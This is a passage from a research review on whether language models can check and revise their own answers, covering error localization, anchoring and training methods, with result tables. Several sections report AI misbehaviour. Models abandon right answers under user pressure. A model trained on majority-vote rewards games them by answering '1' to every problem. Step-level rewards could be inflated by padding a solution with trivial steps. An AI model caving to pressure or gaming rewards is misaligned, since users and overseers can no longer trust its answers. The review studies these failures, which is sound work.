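| Closing brackets | 6.8 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 5.2 |

On average, giving the true location of a mistake corrected 28% of wrong answers and made 7% of right ones wrong. It could affect right answers because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. Giving a random location corrected 14% of wrong answers and made 12% of right ones wrong. By the break-even formula, these average rates would raise accuracy only if it started below about 80% with the true location, or below about 54% with a random one. The rates for right answers made wrong are rough because most tasks had only 45 right answers.

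A model that misses errors has no reason to change a right answer, so this explains why models fix few wrong answers but not why they spoil right ones. A better clue is that, in the same paper, models became much worse at recognising solutions with no mistakes when they checked one step at a time instead of all at once. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check is another chance to object. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will object somewhere in a correct 12-step solution 46% of the time.

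Later results disagree about how much knowing an error's location helps. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini repaired 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also pointed out the most suspicious words. The paper describes the second figure as close to what the true locations achieve. GPT-4o mini still had the wrong solution in its prompt, whereas Tyen and colleagues' software deleted the faulty part in the 2023 experiment. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* also points out that continuing from a correct beginning takes no more ability than writing the first answer did. That paper found that models locate their own errors better when they write their reasoning as separate, clearly bounded thoughts, and that self-correction with this structure produced a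 net gain without outside help.

Li's location hints, which lowered repair rates in two older models, don't contradict the 2023 result, because they were the models' own guesses.

A model can also detect an error without finding its cause. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each. The question is what percentage of the day the custodian spends cleaning. A Qwen2 model divided the 1,200 minutes of cleaning by the 480 minutes in one working day and got 250%. It identified this result as impossible, rechecked its steps and got 250% again. It had left out the other four days, and the correct answer is 50%.

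### Giving way to a request to check

A request to check an answer can suggest that the answer is wrong. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) isolated this effect in *Are You Sure?* by using challenges that contained no information about the question. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, in subjects such as law and science, and a simulated user then challenged each answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

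| Challenge | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the model is absolutely certain | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 |
| User has a PhD and disagrees | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 |

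Adding "I don't think so" to the plain question nearly tripled the loss in accuracy. The models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they could identify weak answers to some extent, but not well enough to avoid a net loss. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of about three. Because 88% of its initial answers were right, it needed a ratio of nearly eight to break even.

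*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that this experiment had no control condition without pressure, so the experiment can't show how much of the seven or eight points lost after the mildest challenges came from implied doubt and how much from answering again. The replies also left little room for reasoning. The software cut them off at 200 tokens, and half of the first answers had ten words or fewer.

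That limit may matter a good deal. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model can write before it answers. When models had room to reason, even an uninformative challenge could prompt them to correct themselves. By contrast, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that uninformative challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, but neither challenges nor repeated questions led models to correct wrong answers.

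Models also give in to pressure more on some questions than on others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with reasoning turned off, on 200 items and under 13 kinds of pressure. The models gave up well-established facts only 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they accepted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. Most concessions on hard items came from models that couldn't reliably solve those items. The paper also tested two models with maximum reasoning, and their concession rates on the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. Whether a model gives in therefore seems to depend on whether it can work out the answer again, and current reasoning models may be much less likely to give in than the models of 2023.

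A revision prompt can apply the same pressure without a user. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), a biased checking prompt turned many more right answers into wrong ones than a neutral prompt did, and far more than the number of wrong answers it corrected. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell so sharply in their 2023 tests because the wrong options often look relevant to the question, which gives a model that is looking for a problem a plausible alternative to choose.

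Training can create a similar habit, which *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* describes as forced correction. The paper compared four ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself. The model scored 50.4% on MATH before this training.

| Training method | Wrong steps flagged (%) | "Self-correction rate" (%) | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 49.9 | 45.3 | 48.5 | 83.3 |
| S²R | 54.6 | 46.5 | 48.7 | 84.4 |
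| SFS-DPO | 33.2 | 28.8 | 51.0 | 86.7 |
| SFS-DPO-R | 35.9 | 23.9 | 51.7 | 87.1 |

In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, the two models that flagged the most errors were the least accurate, and both did worse than the base model. According to the paper, they had learned to follow a correction template whether or not there was an error. That would fit the scores, but confirming it would require counting how often each model flagged a correct step. The self-correction rate doesn't settle the question because the paper uses the term in two ways. It defines the rate as the share of self-corrected solutions that end up right, which would make a high rate a good sign, but discusses it as how often a model corrects itself.

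### Favouring its own text

A model that overrates its own writing will approve changes that don't improve the answer. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) measured this self-bias by comparing the scores that models gave their own text with human scores. In six models, the bias grew as self-refinement continued, across many languages and tasks. The models increasingly made changes that raised the scores they gave themselves without improving quality. Best-of-N selection can similarly favour answers that score well without being better. The paper proposes larger models and accurate external feedback as remedies.

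Some models show little preference for their own revisions. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had models compare their refined outputs with the previous versions. They chose the refined version 52.4% of the time for dialogue replies and 46.5% for acronyms, both close to chance.

Self-bias can also have the opposite effect, making a model keep its first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick with an answer when it saw it labelled as its own. The effect disappeared when the label attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. This bias should protect right answers as well as wrong ones, because self-bias can spoil a right answer only if the model prefers its latest version to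 its earlier one.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that 14 open models without a reasoning mode recovered from errors in their own text only about a third as often, on average, as from the same errors in a user's message. The tests covered errors in trivial questions, grade-school problems and harder mathematics. In one example, a model corrected a user's statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the software inserted the same statement into the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models were often able to correct errors that they had otherwise left in place.

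However, Tsui had inserted these errors, and many were ones the models would not normally make. When Tsui presented models' own errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attributing a model's natural errors to someone else may therefore do little by itself to help the model catch them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's, but doesn't measure whether that removes the blind spot.

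### Missing the knowledge needed to judge

The model may lack the knowledge to recognise many of the errors that remain. A model that has learned that kq/r² holds inside a charged shell will wrongly include the outer shell and then approve the answer, or wrongly change an answer that left the outer shell out. Asking it to check again won't help, because the check relies on the same false rule.

Tsui's experiment partly tests whether models miss errors because they lack knowledge. If a model corrects an error in a user's message but misses the same error in its own text, ignorance can't explain the miss. A model that misses the error in both places may lack the knowledge, or may have failed to apply it twice. The evidence from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* points towards ignorance on hard puzzles, since the models that could solve them rarely gave in. Pang and colleagues' physics results are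 also consistent with this explanation, because missing knowledge was still GPT-3.5's most common type of error after revision with checklists.

A model's ignorance explains why its answers change back and forth better than it explains why accuracy falls. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem and its review amounts to a fresh attempt, it will get 30% of its right answers wrong the second time and correct 70% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy stays at 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7). Accuracy falls only if something makes the second attempt worse than the first, such as a prompt that implies the first answer contains a mistake.

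### New errors in the rewrite

A rewrite can also introduce mistakes even if nobody has criticised the answer. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong will introduce an error into nearly 10% of the correct ten-step derivations it rewrites. It may also leave out part of a good answer, as o4-mini seems to have done in PhysicsEval, where self-revision made its solutions less complete.

The random-location control from Tyen and colleagues comes closest to isolating this effect. PaLM 2 had to continue its solution from an arbitrary point, without receiving a critique or being asked to look for errors. This made between 7% and 16% of its right answers wrong. At the average rates, a model that started with 80% of its answers right would lose about seven percentage points.

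These figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary rewrite. The software kept prompting PaLM 2 for a new step until one differed from the original, up to a limit, so PaLM 2 often couldn't keep a correct step. The researchers had also chosen tasks that PaLM 2 was bad at. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* found that models also made more unnecessary changes when the temperature was above zero, which adds randomness to the output.

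Rewriting errors can't explain much of the damage in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, though, because the answers were labels such as "yes" or "no", which a model could confirm without working anything out again.

### Anchoring on the earlier attempt

Most revision prompts include the earlier answer, and a wrong one can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems without a draft, then again with one or two wrong drafts and an instruction to verify them first. The table shows results for a mathematics competition (HMMT 2025) and a set of science questions (GPQA).

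| Model | HMMT, no draft (%) | HMMT, one wrong draft (%) | GPQA, no draft (%) | GPQA, one wrong draft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 47.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 57.6 | 34.2 |

The strongest models lost little or no accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost well over half. The losses would be smaller on the full benchmarks, because Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that their reference models solved only some of the time.

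An experiment with the Game of 24 tested whether the models were copying the drafts' reasoning. A solution to this puzzle is an arithmetic expression, which can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers at the ends of its branches. The difference between two solutions is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without it, so the models were reusing parts of its structure.

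Accuracy still fell on most benchmarks when the models were told that the draft was wrong, though not on the general-knowledge questions. Models that worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong didn't always recover either. The Nemotron models mostly did, and sometimes did better than without a draft. But GPT-OSS-20B scored 33.9% on the HMMT problems after correctly rejecting the draft, compared with 58.6% without one. (The comparison is rough, because each model rejected drafts on a different set of problems.) The lasting effect of a wrong draft could help explain why many models in earlier experiments did better when they started afresh than when they saw their failed attempt.

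Cleaning up the draft helped more. In one method, the model first planned a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's correct and useful steps. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it reached with no draft. Nemotron-32B reached 92.0% on HMMT, well above its score without a draft. But the method at least doubles the computation and didn't restore every model's accuracy.

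Since these drafts were all wrong, the main experiment shows how anchoring prevents repairs, not how it spoils right answers. A right draft generally raised accuracy. Anchoring can still do harm over several rounds if something else, such as a false alarm, turns a right answer wrong and the new mistake then becomes the anchor. If the right-to-wrong rate r and the wrong-to-right rate w stay the same in every round, accuracy settles where the answers lost equal the answers gained:

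ar = (1 − a)w, so a = w/(r + w)

With r = 0.1 and w = 0.05, for example, a model that starts at 60% accuracy falls to 56% after one round and approaches 33% over further rounds. Anchoring lowers w, which lowers the level at which accuracy settles. Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of decline in GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy fell gradually as it revised its own answers, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers rose.

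### What one bad premise costs in physics

*PhysScope* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of good and bad corrections on solving physics problems with diagrams. Its system stores the premises of a solution, such as readings from the diagram and relations between quantities, and records where each one applies. On 256 problems, the researchers edited a stored premise before Gemini 3.8 Flash solved the problem.

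| Stored premises | Score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote them | 31.92 | – |
| Premise corrected | 34.29 | +2.37 |
| Premise corrupted | 23.57 | −8.35 |
| Premise edited without changing the physics | 31.91 | −0.01 |

The corruption hurt performance about three and a half times as much as the correction helped. The harmless edit made almost no difference, so the false content caused the loss, not the editing itself.

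A simple model shows why losses might exceed gains. Suppose a solution needs n independent premises, each right with probability p, and fails if any of them is wrong. It succeeds with probability pⁿ. Guaranteeing that one premise is right raises this to pⁿ⁻¹, while corrupting one lowers it to zero, so the loss is p/(1 − p) times the gain. With ten premises and p = 0.9, the solution succeeds about 35% of the time. Guaranteeing one premise adds about four percentage points, while corrupting one removes all 35. The actual difference was smaller, perhaps because Gemini still had the original problem and sometimes ignored the false premise.

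If a reviewer's edits had these average effects, it would need to make about three and a half good edits for every bad one to avoid lowering the overall score. The ratio is uncertain because the gain amounts to about six problems' worth of marks, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation. They also chose the edits themselves, so the experiment shows how much harm bad feedback can do but not how often a real critic gives it.

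In the main experiment, reviewing answers with a general prompt did not lower any model's score. Six models answered 986 problems and then reviewed their answers, and their scores rose by between 0 and 1.7 points.

### Which mechanisms depend on the subject?

Giving way to a challenge, self-bias and anchoring aren't limited to physics. They appeared in legal questions, dialogue and number puzzles, and Tsui's blind spot appeared in simple sums. Longer reasoning also creates more chances for a checker to raise a false alarm and for a rewrite to introduce errors.

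In physics, a formula or value may apply only under certain conditions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rope makes an angle of 30° at one moment and 53° at a later one. The model read both angles correctly but used the earlier one to calculate the later speed. A reviewer could check the readings and the arithmetic without finding this mistake. When the researchers switched off the part of PhysScope that tracks where each premise applies, its score on 512 problems fell from 41.2% to 24.3%, although it read the diagrams just as accurately.

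In a long derivation, a valid correction can also leave later steps out of date. PhysScope normally cancels every stored result that depends on a premise it has replaced. Without this feature, its score fell to 35.7%. A model correcting a derivation on its own has to find every later line that used the changed one, or it will mix old and new values.

A small slip with units can cause a large error. In the shells problem, if a model rewrites its solution and doesn't convert 12 cm to metres, the calculated field changes by a factor of 10,000, although a unit check can catch this. These risks aren't unique to physics, because mathematical proofs and computer programs also have long chains of dependent steps and rules that hold only under certain conditions.

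## Can models be trained to check and revise without doing harm?

Training can make models better at judging and revising their answers, and one early method almost stopped a model from changing right answers to wrong ones. Most later papers report only accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether their methods do as little harm. Few of them tested revision outside mathematics.

### What training can change

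A revision prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model checks its answer with the ability it already has. Training can reward the checking itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is usually for a correct final answer, which does little to improve checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen models judge another model's solutions before and after being trained to solve mathematics problems. Two became more accurate judges, by 0.4 and 4.4 points, and the third became 4.6 points less accurate.

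If the model keeps its answer unless the check finds a fault, two things have to go wrong before a right answer is lost. The check has to raise a false alarm, and the rewrite has to end in a wrong answer. Let h be the false alarm rate and s the share of those rewrites that end up wrong. The right-to-wrong rate is then

r = hs

With h = 0.3 and s = 0.5, for example, revision spoils 15% of right answers, and halving either number halves the damage.

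Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, an early reinforcement-learning method for self-revision, in 2024. A model rewarded for a right second answer can simply give its best answer first and then repeat it. That does no harm, but the model doesn't learn to correct anything. SCoRe therefore starts by training the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so that only better revision can raise the reward. It then trains both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

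Kumar and colleagues counted how often revision made right answers wrong and wrong answers right. On MATH, revision lowered the accuracy of the original Gemini 1.5 Flash from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the model was trained to revise, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Their counts imply that training cut the share of right answers that revision made wrong from 30% to about 2%, but raised the share of wrong answers that it corrected only from about 10% to 15%. Most of the improvement in revision therefore came from spoiling fewer right answers.

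### A token that decides whether to revise

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained models to decide explicitly whether to revise an answer. After its first answer, the model writes either the usual end-of-text token or a special "refine" token. If it writes the "refine" token, it then makes a second attempt.

The training uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. In the first stage, the model solves each training problem several times. The preferred output is to stop after a right answer and to write the refine token after a wrong one. In the second stage, the preferred output after a wrong answer is the refine token followed by the reference solution, so the model learns what to write after the token. In one example, a model had to find the price of carrots after three yearly increases of $6 from $120. It added only two increases and answered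 $132, then wrote the refine token and corrected the answer to $138.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K (%) | Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 22.1 | 10.4 | 27.8 |
| Reference solutions and the model's own right answers | 26.2 | 12.6 | 30.8 |
| ReVISE | 28.1 | 13.4 | 33.6 |

The gains over the second method are modest. Of MATH-500's 500 problems, the small model solved four more and the larger one solved 14 more. The order of training mattered, since the small model scored only 22.6% on GSM8K when it learned to judge and correct at the same time.

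Lee and colleagues also tested whether starting over worked as well as revising. Whenever the model wrote the refine token, they had it try again without its old answer, and this did worse than revision. But the comparison may have favored revision, because the software generated the fresh attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and the revisions at zero, and because the second training stage had taught the model to write good solutions after bad ones.

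The paper doesn't give a right-to-wrong rate, and its main results are all in mathematics. Its figures for self-checking suggest that false alarms remained a problem. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model would rate the right one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Training only on judging

Chen and colleagues trained models only to judge answers. Each model solved mathematics problems, and a program labelled its answers right or wrong. The model then judged a selection of these answers, half of them right, and earned rewards only for correct verdicts. The researchers used six mathematics benchmarks to compare these models with versions trained only to solve problems.

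| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Trained to judge: accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve, and wrote much shorter answers. But the models trained to solve may be a weak baseline. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% after training on solving and 74.7% after training on judging. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.5% for the same model with neither kind of training. The comparison is rough because the test settings differed, but training on judging may have added only about a point. For the smallest model, Chen and colleagues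 found that training on judging raised majority-vote scores by between 0 and 3.4 points on four benchmarks.

The evidence that training improves checking is stronger. After training, the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. Also counting its verdicts in a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on Olympiad problems. The untrained model's verdicts made almost no difference on those two sets and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on a third.

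In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered from them more often after training on judging than after training on solving. The experiment did not test how often the model abandons correct reasoning, and all the benchmarks were mathematical.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

A label of "right" or "wrong" can teach a model to give verdicts, but it doesn't show where an error is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get this information from the model itself, which can often find a flaw it would otherwise miss by comparing the attempt with a reference solution. They use two copies of the model. The "teacher" sees the reference solution, and the "student" learns to produce the same feedback without it. During training, the student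 writes its own critiques, and weight updates move its choice of words towards the teacher's. It also earns a reward for correct verdicts.

After training, the student acts as the verifier in a loop. Another copy of the model tries to solve the problem, the verifier accepts or criticises the solution, and the solver revises it until the verifier accepts or 20 rounds are up. The researchers tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts. Accuracy after the loop was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems the model had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%.

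The gains were much larger on SciKnowEval, a benchmark that covers physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.

| Method | Problems Qwen3-8B never solved (%) | Problems it rarely solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0 | 23.6 |

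These tests could have revealed little harm because few answers were right before revision. Even if revision had made all of those wrong, accuracy would have dropped by at most 1.5 points in the first column and 11.5 in the second. Wu and Raghunathan don't report how often revision turned right answers wrong. They do report that when both verifiers approved the same share of solutions, the trained verifier's approvals were three to five times as likely to be correct as the untrained verifier's. This should help on easier problems too.

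Some of the gain in science may also come from knowledge the verifier learned in training. The solver wasn't trained on the reference solutions, and the paper doesn't compare the loop with a solver that was. In mathematics, the researchers first trained the solver until it stopped improving, and the trained verifier still helped.

In another mathematics experiment, researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the written feedback. On the rarely solved problems, critiques from an untrained verifier added 5.2 points over just telling the model that its answer seemed wrong, and critiques from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

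Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside the feedback loop, rewarding it when its answer after feedback was right. Its first answers, given before any feedback, also improved. On the rarely solved mathematics problems, their accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same amount of extra training without the loop gave no gain.

Their solver has access to its old answer when it revises. In *CURE*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write a hint, then start again with the hint but without the old answer. The hint's reward depends on how often attempts that use it succeed, compared with the original attempts. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy rose by 2.8% on the second attempt and by 4.2% after further attempts. The tests covered mathematics and programming.

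### Step-level rewards in physics

Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, turned their earlier physics method, which used a different repair for each type of error, into a training procedure. They applied it to four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters:

1. The model learns to write solutions in a fixed format from 2,494 worked physics problems.
2. It solves a problem, and GPT-4o compares its solution with the reference and identifies the first wrong step and the type of error.
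3. The model receives feedback for that type, much as in the earlier method: an instruction to reread the question, formulas from a reference sheet, or the output of a short program.
4. The model writes a revised solution with its first attempt and the feedback in view. GPT-4o scores the revision, and a weight update makes it more likely, by a larger amount if the score is higher.

The score depends on how far the solution gets before its first error. If step e is the first wrong step out of n, then

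reward = e/(n + 1)

A ten-step solution that goes wrong at step 3 earns a reward of 3/11, or 0.27. One that goes wrong at step 8 earns 0.73, and one with no errors earns 1. This gives the model partial credit for a good start, whereas a reward based only on the final answer would be the same for both wrong solutions.

The procedure assumes that any first attempt scoring above 0.9 is correct and skips it. But under the formula, a ten-step solution with an error in its last step scores 10/11, or 0.91, so the model never gets to correct the error. A model could also raise its score by adding trivial correct steps before an error.

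The published code can also miscount the steps, because it looks for the word "Step" and a number, and assumes there is one step if it finds none. The paper's sample solutions have seven labelled sections instead of numbered steps. A solution in that format with an error in the third section would get a reward of 3/2, more than a perfect solution would get. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that unusual formatting would produce wrong rewards, but it isn't clear how often this happened.

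After training, the models solved problems without GPT-4o or its feedback. The table gives average accuracy on five physics benchmarks.

| Model | Prompt only (%) | With retrieved formulas (%) | Trained on reference solutions (%) | Step-level rewards and feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5 | 41.1 | 37.5 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 64.4 |
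| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.5 | 54.3 | 51.0 | 61.5 |

The new method had the highest average score for every model, 11 to 21 points above prompting alone and 5 to 13 points above retrieved formulas. The abstract reports gains of 17–20% and 10–16%, but these match the results on only one of the five benchmarks, PhysicsQA. Retrieved formulas beat the new method in two cases, both with Qwen on multiple-choice tests.

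The paper also reports that on PhysicsQA, conceptual errors rose from 38.6% to 66.1% of wrong answers for Qwen and from 50.8% to 56.7% for Phi. These percentages can be misleading because the number of wrong answers fell. Converting them to shares of all answers gives a rough picture of what changed.

| Model | Conceptual errors: before → after (% of all answers) | Calculation errors: before → after (% of all answers) |
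|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27 → 33 | 36 → 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71 → 42 | 43 → 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53 → 23 | 27 → 21 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 34 → 27 | 38 → 11 |

Calculation errors fell for every model. Conceptual errors fell for three but rose for Qwen, perhaps because a model can receive the right formula and still misapply it. (The conversion assumes that the errors people classified are typical of all the wrong answers.)

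It is hard to say how much of the accuracy gain came from revision, because training with feedback made 60 passes through the problems, while training on reference solutions made three. The experiment also didn't include a model trained with the same rewards but no feedback. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't record accuracy before and after revision, so we don't know how often revision made a right answer wrong. The models also got almost no practice at leaving right answers alone, because the procedure skips solutions that GPT-4o judges correct. The experiment is good evidence that small models can learn physics from feedback on their mistakes, but it doesn't test whether they can revise safely.

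### Training on answers the model selects itself

In the physics experiment, GPT-4o had the reference solutions. Without such a teacher, a model can select which of its own answers to train on. If it selects wrong ones, training makes those mistakes more common in the next round of answers.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote to choose which answers to reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 answers to each problem and earned a reward for each one that agreed with the majority. On the shells problem, a model that usually answered 37,500 would earn rewards for that mistake.

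At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on mathematics competitions that weren't in the training data. With two of the three training sets, it worked about as well as training on known answers. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few meaningless words and the number 1.

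Answering 1 every time earned high rewards because the answers always agreed. Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid this collapse within the length of their experiments. They could stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, train on the original model's majority answers without updating them, or train on only the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the model never revised an answer, so they could not measure how often revision turns right answers into wrong ones.

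Checking solutions against known answers doesn't completely solve the problem, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compares several filters for the solutions a model learns from. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem and was then trained on those that passed the filter. The strictest filter required a right final answer and used a program to check the arithmetic, the consistency of intermediate values, and basic constraints, such as that the number of people can't be negative.

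| Solutions kept | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Those matching the majority | 80.5 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Those with a right final answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 |
| Those that also passed the reasoning checks | 80.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 |

In the first round, the strictest filter rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct final answers. Accuracy rose in every round only with this filter. Accuracy also rose on MATH-500, from 45.5% to 51.2%, although all the training problems came from GSM8K.

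Some of the rejected solutions, which Zhang calls "lucky guesses", may have been sound. A solution in which a reasoning model makes a slip and then corrects it could fail the checks, so the filter might remove useful examples of self-correction. The filter also doesn't guarantee that every step is right, because a solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of the calculations that the program can read are correct.

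The random filter's poor result may partly reflect having less data, since it kept only 7,473 solutions in the first round, compared with 30,983 for the strictest filter. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to finish in time, because the tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Zhang tested only mathematics and, as in the majority-vote experiment, did not include a revision step.

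Qi and colleagues did include revision, without using known answers. A Gemma 3 model tried to solve puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. The model judged each solution and revised those it judged incorrect. If it then judged the revision correct, the two solutions became a training pair, with the revision preferred. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

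| Model | Before training (%) | Trained on its own verdicts (%) | Trained on its own revisions (%) | Trained with known answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

(The second column of results gives the best of four settings for how sure the model had to be of its verdict.)

Training on its own revisions gave the largest model 87% of the gain it got from training on known answers, and the mid-sized model 72%. The smallest model gained nothing. Qi and colleagues report that small models often turned right solutions into wrong ones when revising, which would put bad examples into the training data. A model therefore seems to need some skill at checking before it can learn from its own revisions.

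They didn't test training on revisions outside these puzzles. The simpler method, training on verdicts alone, had little effect on mathematics. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.8% to 77.4% and left its accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged. Even on the puzzles, it hardly changed the share the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. The model had mostly become more consistent on puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

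## When is it better to revise, to sample again, or to leave the answer alone?

Revision helps when it fixes more answers than it breaks. Sampling again helps when the right answer is the most common one among the samples or when a verifier can pick it out. Otherwise, it is usually best to keep the first answer.

### Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Verification methods assume that a model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this by measuring the generation-verification gap:

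gap(G, V) = J(G[V]) − J(G)

G is the model that writes the answers, V is the model that judges them, and J is average accuracy. G[V] is G's answers weighted by V's scores. In the main experiments, one model did both jobs. It wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once, and the software discarded the low-scoring ones. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128. A relative version divides the gain on each question by the share of answers that were wrong, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

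If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the gap on one question is the accuracy ceiling from the section on selection minus p, the chance that an answer is right. With t and f again as the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, this gives

gap = p(1 − p)(t − f)/(pt + (1 − p)f)

The gap is zero if t equals f, or if the model never writes a right answer, however good the verifier is.

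Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, with up to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, almost no way of asking for a verdict helped the smallest models. When models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, but the absolute gap did not. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot.

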